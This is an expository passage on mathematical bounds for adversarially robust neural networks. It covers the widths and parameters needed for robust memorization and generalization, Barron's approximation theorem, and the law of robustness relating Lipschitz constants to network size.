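The table gives the bounds by Li and colleagues in the notation used here, without constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Task | Parameters that suffice | Parameters that some cases require |
|---|---|---|
| n training examples, with r < R/2 | nd·log(d/r), plus n times a power of log(n/r) | √(nd) |
| Any separated classes | (1/(R − r))^d | (1/2R)^(d/2), even at r = 0 |
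| Linearly separable classes | (1/(R − r))^d | (1/2R)^((d−1)/6) |
| Classes on a k-dimensional surface | (√d/(R − r))^k̃, where k̃ is at most proportional to k·log d | (√(k/d)/(2R))^(k/2) |

Robustness around the training examples takes far fewer parameters than robustness on new inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd, the number of training images times the input dimension, is about 150 million, and newer constructions need fewer parameters than that. The gap between training examples and new inputs is consistent with the robust overfitting seen in experiments, in which networks fit attacked training images but not attacked test images.

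If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from d to roughly k·log d. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe an MNIST digit. With k = 10 and all unknown constants set to 1, a network of size about 10¹³⁵ is sufficient for MNIST, compared with 10²³⁶ cells before. A network that large is still impractical. The theorem also requires the surface to have a simple division into patches, and it covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, which an attacker who changes pixels freely can leave.

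### Barron's theorem

The exponential bounds concern the worst functions of a large class. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a smaller class for which the approximation rate doesn't get worse as d grows. The Fourier transform ĝ writes the target g as a mixture of waves, where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of each wave. Define

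C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |ĝ(ω)| dω,

which adds up the sizes of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. For every probability distribution on a ball of radius B around the origin, some two-layer network with m sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most

(2BC)²/m.

The root-mean-square error is therefore at most 2BC/√m.

The proof uses random sampling. Each wave varies in only one direction, so we can build it from steps in that direction. Apart from a constant, g is therefore an average of many scaled sigmoidal units, each at most 2BC in magnitude. If we draw m of these units at random and average them, the expected squared error is at most (2BC)²/m for any d, so at least one draw has a squared error within this bound.

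We must choose the units to suit the target. Barron also proves that if we fix m functions in advance and adjust only their weights in the sum, the squared error for the worst target falls no faster than m^(−2/d). For d = 100, using a million functions instead of one reduces this lower bound by only about 24%.

The dimension can still enter through C. Barron lists many examples:

- For the Gaussian function e^(−‖x‖²/2), C is at most √d. With d = 100 and B = 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 takes at most 40,000 units.
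- For a ridge function, which varies in only one direction, C doesn't depend on d.
- Any function with enough continuous derivatives (about d/2 of them) has a finite C on a bounded region, but C may be exponentially large.
- Radial functions, which depend only on ‖x‖, usually have a C that is exponential in d, although the Gaussian is an exception. Giving the network the squares of the coordinates as extra inputs can make C much smaller.

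The distance score often does not have a finite C, because a function with finite C is continuously differentiable and the distance score usually has kinks. We can smooth the kinks, but C may then be exponentially large.

Even when C is small, Barron's bound covers only the mean squared error, so a few misclassified inputs may still lie close to most other inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) prove that such errors are unavoidably close to most points on a high-dimensional sphere. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, wherever the errors are. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a cap containing 1% of the sphere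 extends almost to its equator.

Robustness therefore calls for a uniform bound, and there are such bounds for targets of Barron's kind. According to *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025), Barron himself proved a uniform rate of 1/√m for threshold units. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, quote a bound by Klusowski and Barron for ReLU units, whose uniform error is at most a constant times

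v √(d + log m) · m^(−1/2 − 1/d).

Here v is like C but weights each wave by its squared frequency. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives ½ + 3/(2d) as the best possible exponent of 1/m for a closely related class, only slightly better than ½ when d is large. If a score has a fixed margin and slope, and v grows at most polynomially with d, a robust network exists whose width is polynomial in d. The Gaussian is an example, since its v is at most d².

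### Random hidden units

Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, ask how wide a network must be if its hidden weights and biases are random and only the output weights can be adjusted. Write ε for the root-mean-square error over the cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. For the worst L-Lipschitz target, the minimum width is exponential in the smaller of

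(L/ε)² log(dε²/L² + 2) and d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2),

up to constant factors. If L/ε is fixed, the width is polynomial in d, and if d is fixed, it is polynomial in L/ε. When both grow, it can be exponential.

The proof again splits the target into waves, this time with whole-number frequency vectors. Waves with frequency much above L/ε are steep, so an L-Lipschitz function can contain very little of any one of them, and the approximation can leave them out. The frequency vectors of the remaining waves are the points with whole-number coordinates in a ball of radius proportional to L/ε. In 100 dimensions there are 201 such points within radius 1, 20,001 within radius √2 and about 64 million within radius 2. The random units must be able to reproduce any of the remaining waves. But combinations of m units lie in an m-dimensional space, which can't be close to most of a much larger set of mutually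 orthogonal waves.

Training the hidden weights can avoid the need for such a wide network. One of the hard targets is a multiple of sin(π(x₁ + … + x₅₀)) with d = 100, and approximating it takes at least 2.5 × 10²⁸ random units. Because it is a ridge function, about 100 ReLU units can follow its peaks and troughs closely enough if they all use the direction x₁ + … + x₅₀.

These widths are for average error, which is a weak requirement on a high-dimensional cube. An L-Lipschitz function varies so little there that some constant approximates it with a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.64L, even though a constant score puts every input in the same class. Hsu and colleagues note that earlier uniform bounds for random ReLU units are always exponential in d, and that their own result doesn't imply that any Lipschitz function has a uniform approximation of polynomial width.

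### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues studied two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The classes are 0.3 apart in ℓ2, so R = 0.15. 100 dimensions are enough to show how the width can stay small.

The number of cells makes the task look hopeless. For r = 0.1, the distance score can be off by up to 0.05. In 100 dimensions, a cube whose corners are 0.05 from its centre has side 0.01. The region where every coordinate is between −1.4 and 1.4 contains 280¹⁰⁰ of these cubes, or about 10²⁴⁵.

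But the classes differ only in ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x₁₀₀², and each term depends on a single coordinate. We can approximate t² on the interval from −1.4 to 1.4 by joining 49 evenly spaced points on its graph with straight lines. The resulting 48 pieces each cover an interval of length 0.058, and together they take 48 ReLU units and a constant. Each piece lies above t² by at most a quarter of the square of that length, or 0.00085. Over 100 coordinates, the error is at most 0.085, and subtracting half of that from the total makes η about 0.043.

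The resulting two-layer network has 100 × 48 = 4,800 units. Its target is the score ‖x‖² − 1.345, which has margin γ = 0.345 on both spheres and a slope of at most 2.8 where ‖x‖ ≤ 1.4. The guaranteed radius is

(γ − η)/L = (0.345 − 0.043)/2.8 ≈ 0.108,

so the network is robust at r = 0.1, out of a possible 0.15. The slope is smaller near the boundary than at ‖x‖ = 1.4, and a direct calculation with a better threshold gives a radius of about 0.13.

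This holds for every point on either sphere, so the robust test error at r = 0.1 is zero. As d grows, the pieces must shrink like 1/√d to keep the total error fixed, so the width grows like d^(3/2), reaching about 820,000 at d = 3,072. With the activation ψ(t) = t², a network needs only d units to compute ‖x‖² exactly.

Trained networks don't necessarily find such a solution. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

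They also trained a network with one hidden layer and ψ(t) = t². After a rotation of the input, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1. The network classifies both spheres perfectly exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.69 and 1. After training on a million points, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range. For almost every point, all the coordinates contribute to the sum, so the errors in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point toward a direction whose coefficient is outside the range.

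### Easy targets, hard targets and a second hidden layer

The spheres are easy for a two-layer network because the label depends on a sum of one-variable functions and changes only once as that sum increases. The grid labelling by Li and colleagues is hard because a robust classifier has to store a separate label for each of exponentially many points. The distance score is 1-Lipschitz in both problems, so we can't tell from its slope which one is easy.

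The number of simple pieces in each class is often more informative. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* considers classes made of finitely many convex pieces and networks with two random hidden layers. If the pieces are bounded and a positive distance apart, the sufficient widths grow at most linearly with the intrinsic dimension when the rest of the geometry is fixed. Expanding each piece by r keeps it convex, so the result extends to robust classification as long as the expanded pieces remain a positive distance apart. But the bound on the second layer's width is exponential in the number of pieces in one of the classes, and for the grid that number is itself exponential in d.

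Concentric shells with alternating labels are harder than two spheres because the label changes several times as ‖x‖ increases. A network with two hidden layers can compute ‖x‖² in the first and apply the right function to it in the second. Safran and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of width polynomial in d is also enough to approximate any 1-Lipschitz radial function on the unit ball to a fixed uniform error η. The distance score for shells is radial and 1-Lipschitz, so this result covers robust classification of shells at any fixed R and ρ. However, the degree of the polynomial grows like η⁻⁹. For the two spheres, scaled down to fit in the unit ball, the degree would be around 10¹³, ignoring unknown constants, while the direct construction has degree 3/2.

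A width polynomial in both d and 1/η is not always enough for one hidden layer, at least if the weights are no more than exponentially large. It is enough for two hidden layers when the function is radial. The second layer therefore matters most when there are many thin shells, where R is small and the score must be accurate.

ReLU networks with two hidden layers can also separate some unbounded classes that networks with one hidden layer cannot separate at any finite width. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* gives an example in three dimensions. The inputs are the points whose coordinates all have absolute value at least 1, and the label is the sign of the product x₁x₂x₃. Although the classes are 2 apart, a ReLU network needs two hidden layers to classify every input correctly.

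For bounded classes, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) show in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (a different paper with the same main title) that a second hidden layer can save exponentially many units even when the target is gently sloping. Their inputs encode q pairs of bits, and the label is 1 if the number of pairs with two ones is odd. A network with two hidden layers and width 2q computes the label exactly. Its first layer detects the pairs with two ones, and its second turns their count into odd or even. With one hidden layer, the mean squared error exceeds 1/400 unless the width or the weights are exponential in q. This bound concerns approximating labels of 0 and 1, so it does not directly rule out a narrow one-hidden-layer network whose outputs have the right signs.

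The encoding also gives each bit string its own marker, a point in 2q further coordinates. The markers keep different strings at least 0.28 apart in ℓ2, so R is at least 0.14 for every q. But the small network with two hidden layers does not use the markers, and a change of 1/(4√q) in one coordinate can flip a bit and change the predicted class. For q = 100 this change is 0.025, and it shrinks as q grows. The second layer makes the label easy to compute, but this network is robust only to changes much smaller than R.

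## How wide must it be to stay robust around its training examples?

Robust memorization, which concerns only the balls around the n training examples, takes much less width than robustness on new inputs. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set) and ρ = 0.5 in ℓ2, some datasets need at least 768 units in the first hidden layer, and a deep network of width 3,078 can robustly memorize any of them. A two-layer network can need far more width than 3,078, for a reason that has little to do with robustness.

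As with the sufficient widths, only the ratio ρ matters for these lower bounds, since rescaling a dataset doesn't change the width it needs.

### Changes that the first layer ignores

Let W be the matrix whose m rows are the weight vectors of the first hidden layer. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to an input leaves every unit in that layer unchanged, and therefore the output too. These changes δ form the null space of W, which has dimension at least d − m. Kim and colleagues use it to prove that, for every n and d, there is a dataset that forces

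m ≥ ρ² min(n − 1, d)

at every ρ between 0 and 1, however many layers follow the first.

The simplest case has n = d + 1 examples. The origin is in the negative class, and the d unit vectors e₁, …, e_d are in the positive class, where eⱼ has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Each unit vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so R = ½ and r = ρ/2.

Suppose some vector v in the null space lies less than ρ away from eⱼ. Adding half of v − eⱼ to eⱼ and subtracting the other half from the origin moves each point by less than r, and the resulting points differ by exactly v. The first layer gives them the same values, so the network gives them the same class, although one belongs to a positive ball and the other to the negative ball. A robust network therefore needs every eⱼ to be at least ρ away from the null space.

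This is impossible with few units. The distance from eⱼ to the null space is the length of its projection onto the span of the m weight vectors. If u₁, u₂, … is an orthonormal basis of that span, the squared distance is the sum of the squares of the basis vectors' jth coordinates. The squared distances for all j add up to the number of basis vectors, which is at most m. So at least one of the d squared distances is at most m/d, and ρ² ≤ m/d.

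A single unit with weights (1, 1, −1) in three dimensions is an example of the collision. Each standard basis vector is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 from the null space of the weights, so the argument rules out ρ = 0.6, where r = 0.3. Moving e₁ to (5/6, −1/6, 1/6) and the origin to (1/6, 1/6, −1/6) shifts each by about 0.29, which is less than r. Both new points have a dot product of ½ with the weights, so the unit gives them the same output.

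With fewer than d + 1 examples, the same proof works with n − 1 unit vectors. With more than d + 1, Kim and colleagues add positive examples at 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, which leave R unchanged. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the bound is 0.25 × 3,072 = 768 units at ρ = 0.5, 31 at ρ = 0.1 and 2,489 at ρ = 0.9.

A two-layer network can meet the bound on this dataset. The network splits the 3,072 coordinates into 768 groups of four, and each hidden unit computes ReLU(s − ½), where s is the sum of the coordinates in its group. The score is the sum of the units' outputs minus a small constant. A change of ℓ2 size r alters a sum of four coordinates by at most 2r, which is less than ½ when ρ < 0.5. Every unit therefore stays at zero near the origin, and at least one unit is active near each positive example.

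Without the robustness requirement, one unit would be enough, because the sum of all the coordinates separates the classes. That classifier is robust only for ρ < 1/√3072, or about 0.018. Raising ρ to 0.5 multiplies the necessary width by 768.

### When the budget is in ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ ball is a cube that contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so collisions are easier to produce. The unit vectors and the origin are also at distance 1 in ℓ∞, and the lower bound ρ² min(n − 1, d) still holds. At the CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.29, the bound is about 260 units. It applies to the hardest dataset of that size and does not determine how many units the CIFAR-10 images themselves need.

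Above ρ = ½, the required first-layer width jumps to the full input dimension d. If the first layer's weight matrix has a nonzero vector in its null space, we can rescale that vector so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, say coordinate j, is 1. Half of this vector differs from eⱼ by at most ½ in every coordinate. Splitting that difference equally between eⱼ and the origin moves each by at most ¼ per coordinate, which is within budget once ρ ≥ ½. The moved points then differ by a vector in the null space, so the first layer gives them the same output. To rule this out, the first layer needs at least d units. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this at ρ = 0.8 for n > d. Kim and colleagues extended it to every ρ above ½ and, with min(n − 1, d) in place of d, to smaller datasets.

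Just below ρ = ½, groups of two coordinates work on the same dataset, so 1,536 units are enough. The necessary width at least doubles, to 3,072, as ρ passes ½.

With enough examples, every width below d fails even at small ρ. Yu and colleagues place one example in the middle and surround it with examples of another class whose cubes together form a closed shell. The network's output does not change along a null direction, and any null direction through the central example has to cross the shell. In the plane at ρ = ¼, a ring of 32 examples is enough to make any network whose first layer has one unit fail. In d dimensions the shell takes 9^d − 7^d examples, so for images the construction needs an impossibly large dataset. It still shows that the necessary width depends on n as well as on ρ and d.

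### How the tolerated radius shrinks with n

Egosi and colleagues work out this dependence for widths below d. They measure the radius by σ/δ, where δ is the full distance between the classes. This ratio equals r/(2R) = ρ/2 in the notation used here, so the constants below are twice theirs. Their main result is that, for a fixed dimension, the largest ρ guaranteed to be achievable on every dataset with width m shrinks roughly like n^(−2/m).

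A network narrower than d has to reduce the dimension in its first layer. One way is to project the inputs orthogonally onto a random m-dimensional subspace. This multiplies the distances between examples by about √(m/d), but the ball around each example keeps its radius r, so the projected balls stay apart only if r is small enough.

A random projection from d = 3,072 to m = 192 dimensions typically shrinks a distance to a quarter of its length. The chance that a given distance shrinks to less than a tenth is below 10⁻³⁴, and 50,000 examples have only about 1.25 billion pairs. Almost every random projection therefore keeps examples of different classes at least 0.2R apart, so their balls stay disjoint for every ρ below 0.1. A deep network can then memorize the projected balls. With 192 in place of d, the theorem for width d + 6 shows that a total width of 198 is enough, compared with a lower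 bound of 31 at ρ = 0.1.

Narrower layers sometimes shrink distances much more than is typical. The probability that a projection shrinks a given distance to less than a share s of the typical length is below (1.65s)^m. There are at most n² pairs, so some projection spares all of them if this probability is about 1/n², which makes s proportional to n^(−2/m). The balls have to fit into what is left. Egosi and colleagues conclude that, for any dataset, a network of width m between 7 and d + 5 can be robust in ℓ2 whenever

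ρ ≤ 0.15 · √((m − 6)/d) · n^(−2/(m − 6)).

For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, width 46 is enough at ρ = 0.01.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual tool for such projections, guarantees a linear map into about log n dimensions that nearly preserves all the distances among n points. This is not enough here, because the map may stretch the balls. Egosi and colleagues give an example with the origin and e₁, in which the map sends x to (x₁ − x₂/r, x₃, x₄, …). The images of the two examples stay at distance 1, but shifting the origin by −r in its second coordinate gives it the same image as e₁. They therefore bound the probability that the projection nearly flattens any direction in a cone around each difference between examples. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem more simply by using a version of the lemma restricted to orthogonal projections, which never increase distances.

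The exponent 2/m also appears in the lower bound. For every m < d, if

ρ > 4832 · n^(−2/m),

there is a dataset that no network of width m can robustly memorize, whatever its depth. Place all the examples in a subspace of dimension m + 1. The null space of a width-m layer contains at least one line in that subspace, and a collision occurs if the line passes close enough to the difference between two examples of different classes. About (1/ρ)^m suitably placed differences are enough to catch every line. Since n examples produce on the order of n² differences, this becomes possible when ρ is around n^(−2/m). In the actual construction, one class covers a small sphere finely and the other covers a larger concentric sphere more coarsely.

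For ρ to stay fixed as n grows, the width must grow at least like log n. Logarithmic growth is also sufficient if ρ is below a small multiple of 1/√d, or if m is a fixed fraction of d and ρ is below a suitable constant. If robustness is not required, a constant width is enough. Egosi and colleagues cite a construction by Vardi and colleagues that fits any n distinct examples with width 12.

The constants make the lower bound weak at realistic sizes. At n = 50,000 and ρ = 0.5, it requires only 3 units, compared with 768 from the unit vectors. It does not rule out width 12 until n exceeds about 10²².

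The first bound also has a factor of √(m/d) that the second lacks. Egosi and colleagues left open whether the tolerated radius has to depend on d. Kim and colleagues' result limits ρ to √(m/d) when n > d, so the radius must depend on d in that case. Once m is at least 2 ln n, the factor n^(−2/m) is at least 1/e, and the bounds agree up to a constant. For narrower networks, the known limit is the smaller of √(m/d) and a multiple of n^(−2/m), but the constructions achieve only about the product of the two.

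### Parameters across the range of ρ

Width is only part of a deep network's size. Kim and colleagues also count parameters, including weights that are zero. The parameter counts they find sufficient for ℓ2 are below, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and an extra term of d for the connections to the input.

| Range of ρ | Upper end for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 | Parameters that suffice | Correct on |
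|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | 0.00000007 | √n | the whole of every ball |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | 0.0036 | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | all but an arbitrarily small share of every ball |
| from there to 1 | 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ | the whole of every ball |

In the first range, robustness requires no extra parameters, because about √n are enough and some labellings of n points already require that many when r = 0. The construction projects the data to about log n dimensions, divides that space into a grid, and numbers the cells. The rest of the network only has to memorize a label for each occupied cell's number. A ReLU network is continuous, so its numbering is wrong in thin strips along the cell boundaries. If the balls are tiny, some shift of the grid keeps all n of them clear of these strips. The more balls there are, the smaller they must be, so the range ends at a ρ proportional to 1/n. For a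 dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that ρ is about four million times smaller than the usual ratio.

The guarantee in the second range is weaker than robust memorization because some balls cross the strips. A random point in such a ball is almost certainly classified correctly, but an attacker can choose a point in the strip. The network with narrow spikes has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues show that adding threshold units, whose outputs can jump, removes the errors.

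The parameter count rises steeply as ρ increases. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives about 29 billion parameters for 50,000 examples. The first layer alone needs at least 768 × 3,072 parameters, or about 2.4 million. The minimum number needed is somewhere between these two figures, but it isn't known where.

A second lower bound comes from the labels that robustness requires at points other than the examples. Choose k coordinates and any pattern of signs. Put a positive example at the point whose k coordinates are 1 or −1 according to the pattern, and a negative example at the opposite point. If ρ ≥ √(1 − 1/k), the balls around these two examples together reach all k of the corresponding unit vectors, and the pattern determines which ball reaches each vector. Two examples therefore fix k labels, and n/2 such pairs placed far apart fix kn/2. Comparing this with the VC dimension shows that the network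 needs on the order of √(n/(1 − ρ²)) parameters. The bound stops rising at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), where it reaches the √(nd) of Li and colleagues.

### What carries over to two-layer networks

The lower bounds on the width of the first hidden layer apply directly to a two-layer network, which has only one hidden layer. The upper bounds all use deep networks, so they don't show that a two-layer network of the same width can be robust around its training examples.

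The construction by Yu and colleagues for ℓ∞ shows what the depth is for. For each example xᵢ with a positive label yᵢ, it computes

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢ/(2R − 2r) × dᵢ(x), where dᵢ(x) is the distance by which x lies outside the cube of radius r around xᵢ, summed over coordinates.

Eᵢ equals yᵢ inside the cube around example i and is at most 0 inside the cube of any example with a different label. The network outputs the largest of the Eᵢ and 0, which is the right label on every cube for any r < R. One hidden layer can compute each Eᵢ, but it can't take the maximum. Adding the Eᵢ instead would fail, because each one decreases without bound away from its own cube and would outweigh the others. The network therefore processes the examples one after another, with width 3d + 1 and 2n layers, so for 50,000 examples it has about 100,000 layers.

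In the worst case, a two-layer network must be much wider than a deep one. If n examples lie on a line with alternating labels, the score must change sign n − 1 times. It has at most m + 1 straight pieces along the line, so m must be at least n − 2. For 50,000 examples that is 49,998 units, about sixteen times the width that is always enough for a deep network. The requirement is the same at ρ = 0, so robustness isn't its cause. If the points are evenly spaced, n − 1 units are enough at every ρ below 1. The unit vectors are a more informative example of how robustness affects width, because the width they require rises from 1 to ρ²d as the radius grows.

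Yu and colleagues also prove that n units, which can fit any labels when r = 0, are not always enough for robust memorization with five or more classes. Their examples again lie on a line, with ρ = 0.8, and need at least 2(n − 4) units. The doubling depends on rounding the network's single output to the nearest whole number to get the class. The output must therefore stay within ½ of the label throughout each ball and rise or fall steeply in the short gaps between balls, which takes two folds per gap. A network with one score per class could alternate between the same two labels with one fold per example.

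For arbitrary datasets in many dimensions, Yu and colleagues rely on the universal approximation argument for two-layer networks, which gives no number.

Finding a narrow robust network can be hard even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any two-layer network of width 2 can robustly memorize a given dataset at a given ℓ∞ radius. They translate a logical formula into a set of examples. Some examples force the weights on all coordinates to be nearly equal in size, so that their signs represent an assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. The others can be classified robustly only if every clause has at least one true part and one false part. The proof covers only width 2, and Yu and colleagues leave the question open for larger networks.

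A two-layer network may also need many more units to have a small Lipschitz constant than to be robust. If the examples are again the origin and the unit vectors in ℓ∞, and their scores must be exactly 1 and −1, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is 1/R = 2, for which the ratio γ/L guarantees the full radius R. Any score with this constant must equal 1 − 2 max(x₁, …, x_d) wherever all the coordinates are between 0 and ½, because it must fall at the maximum rate all the way from the origin to each unit vector. This function has a crease wherever two coordinates tie for the largest. But the crease of a ReLU unit runs along an entire hyperplane, including places where a third coordinate is larger and the function is smooth. So no two-layer network of any width can produce these scores with L = 2 exactly.

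By Eckstein's theorem, a wide enough network can bring L as close to 2 as desired, but once L is close enough, the network needs at least one unit for every pair of coordinates. For d = 3,072 that is about 4.7 million units, although 3,072 units are enough to be robust at every ρ below 1. The proof of the 4.7 million figure applies only when L is within about 10⁻²⁷ of 2, so it does not rule out a much narrower network with a slightly steeper score.

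## How does width limit the smoothness of a network that fits noisy labels?

A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units that fits n random labels at n random points has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. A smooth fit therefore needs about one hidden unit per example, while a steep fit needs only about one for every d examples, where d is the input dimension. The bound limits the radius γ/L within which a narrow network's prediction is guaranteed not to change around an example with margin γ. The network may still have no errors near the examples, because its steep regions may lie far from them.

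### The conjectured law

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, proposed the bound as a conjecture. They draw n points independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions and toss a fair coin for each label, 1 or −1. According to the conjecture, there is a constant c > 0 such that, with high probability, every two-layer network with a Lipschitz activation that fits all the labels has

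L ≥ c√(n/m)

on the sphere. They also conjectured that some activation achieves this rate at every width from about n/d to about n.

The labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorize them, which takes surprisingly few units. Baum showed in 1988 that n/d threshold units, rounded up, can fit any two-class labelling of n points in d dimensions, provided the points are in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments). In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues observed that four times as many ReLU units can fit arbitrary real labels.

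When n = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, a network can fit the labels with 1,000 threshold units or 4,000 ReLU units, but the conjectured bound falls to a constant only at around a million units.

| Width m | Adjustable numbers (rounded) | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 31.6 |
| 4,000 | 4 million | 15.8 |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1 |

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, and even the closest two of these million points are about 1.25 apart, so R ≈ 0.62. The distance score, divided by R and clipped between −1 and 1, therefore fits every label with a slope of at most about 1.6. If c were 1, a network with 4,000 units would need L ≥ 15.8 to fit them. Its margin at the examples is 1, so its slope could guarantee a radius of at most 0.063, about a tenth of R.

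### Networks with a gentle slope

With one unit per example, a smooth fit is easy to write down. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj give example i the unit

10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9).

On the sphere, this unit is zero except on a small cap around xᵢ, where it rises to 1 at xᵢ. The caps of two examples are disjoint if xᵢ·xⱼ < 0.62, and the largest dot product between any two of the million points is about 0.22. Multiplying each unit by its label and adding the results gives a network of width n that fits every label. At most one unit is active at any point of the sphere or of the ball inside it, so the network's slope never exceeds 10 along the straight line between any two points.

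Wider caps have smaller slopes. Shmalo starts them at 0.75 instead of 0.9 and proves that the network's Lipschitz constant is below 5, provided that no dot product between two examples exceeds 1/8 in absolute value. This network has width 2n because each example has a second unit that stops the rise at xᵢ·x = 1. On the sphere, xᵢ·x never exceeds 1, so the second units are always zero there and n units compute the same function. In the running example, millions of pairs violate the 1/8 condition, but caps that start at 0.8 are still disjoint and give a slope of at most 5.

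A narrower network can use one unit for each group of k examples with the same label, so that m = n/k. Let w be the shortest vector with w·x = 1 for all k examples in a group. Since the examples are nearly perpendicular, w has length about √k. The unit 2 ReLU(w·x − ½) then equals 1 on the group, and if k is small enough compared with d/log n, it equals 0 at every other example. Groups of four work in the running example and reduce the width to 250,000.

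The caps are now so large that they overlap. A point x on the sphere activates a unit with weight vector w when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 1/(2√k). If the weight vectors were exactly perpendicular, the squares of these cosines would add up to at most 1, so up to about 4k units could be active at once. Each has slope 2√k, and together they could reach a slope of about 4k. The Lipschitz constant therefore grows like n/m instead of √(n/m). Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj prove an upper bound of a constant times (n/m)·log d for this construction.

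They do reach the conjectured rate near the smallest possible width, with a polynomial activation and an approximate fit. In the simplest case, ψ(t) = t² and

f(x) = y₁(x₁·x)² + y₂(x₂·x)² + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)².

The function f is a quadratic form with a d × d matrix, so rewriting it in terms of the matrix's eigenvectors reduces the number of units from n to d, and L is of order √(n/d). At each training example, the other examples contribute an error of typical size √(3n)/d. For d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the error is about 0.17, which is small compared with a label of 1. At n = 1,000,000 it would be about 1.7, larger than the labels, so the quadratic construction works only when n is somewhat smaller than d². Higher even powers cover larger n.

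### Counting gently sloping functions

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general lower bound with a short counting argument. It relies on a property of the inputs called isoperimetry: for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere has this property, and so does a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate. In high dimension, a gently sloping function is therefore nearly constant on such data.

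Fix a function f before drawing the data. It cannot be near 1 on a sizable share of the sphere and near −1 on another, so one of these two sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). About half the examples have the corresponding label, and the probability that f fits them all is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. If the network can compute N different functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless

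L ≥ √(nd/log N), up to a constant.

For L = 10 in the running example, each function has a chance of about e^(−10,000,000) of fitting the noisy labels. A network of width 1,000 has about a million parameters. If each parameter could take only 20,000 values, the network could represent fewer than e^(10,000,000) functions, so we would not expect any of them to fit.

Real parameters take infinitely many values, but functions with nearly equal parameters are nearly equal. If the p parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, a finite grid represents all the functions closely enough, and log N is about p times a logarithm. The result is

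L ≥ √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

A two-layer network has p ≈ md, so the bound √(nd/p) becomes √(n/m). The theorem also covers inexact fits. If the labels lie between −1 and 1 and have noise variance σ², any network whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of order (ε/σ)√(nd/p) or more.

The argument covers networks of any fixed depth. It also covers pruned networks, because a network with only s nonzero weights counts as having about s parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, improves the small network's trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

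The rate is also the best possible for general functions. A sum of n smooth bumps, one around each example, has n(d + 1) parameters and a constant slope. Projecting the data to p/n dimensions first gives the rest of the trade-off curve. These functions are not two-layer networks, so they do not settle the second conjecture.

The limit on the size of the parameters leaves the first conjecture unproved as well, because Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj allow arbitrary weights. With two hidden layers, the limit is necessary. Bubeck and Sellke construct a "three-layer" network with a single adjustable number a, as follows:

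1. The coordinate hyperplanes cut the sphere into 2^d pieces, one for each pattern of signs. Up to 2^d/100 random points mostly fall into different pieces.
2. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the pieces. After removing thin strips along the hyperplanes, each labelling extends to a function with a slope of order d^(3/2).
3. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which writes any continuous function of several variables using sums and functions of one variable, a network with a suitable activation can compute each of these functions exactly. One very complicated activation serves them all, and the number a selects which function to compute.

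With high probability, some value of a then fits at least three quarters of the labels. For d = 30, the construction handles 10.7 million points with a slope of order 30^(3/2) ≈ 164, while the formula √(nd/p) with p = 1 would require about 18,000. The network can have a smaller slope than the law requires because it stores the labels in the binary digits of a, which can number about a billion.

### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

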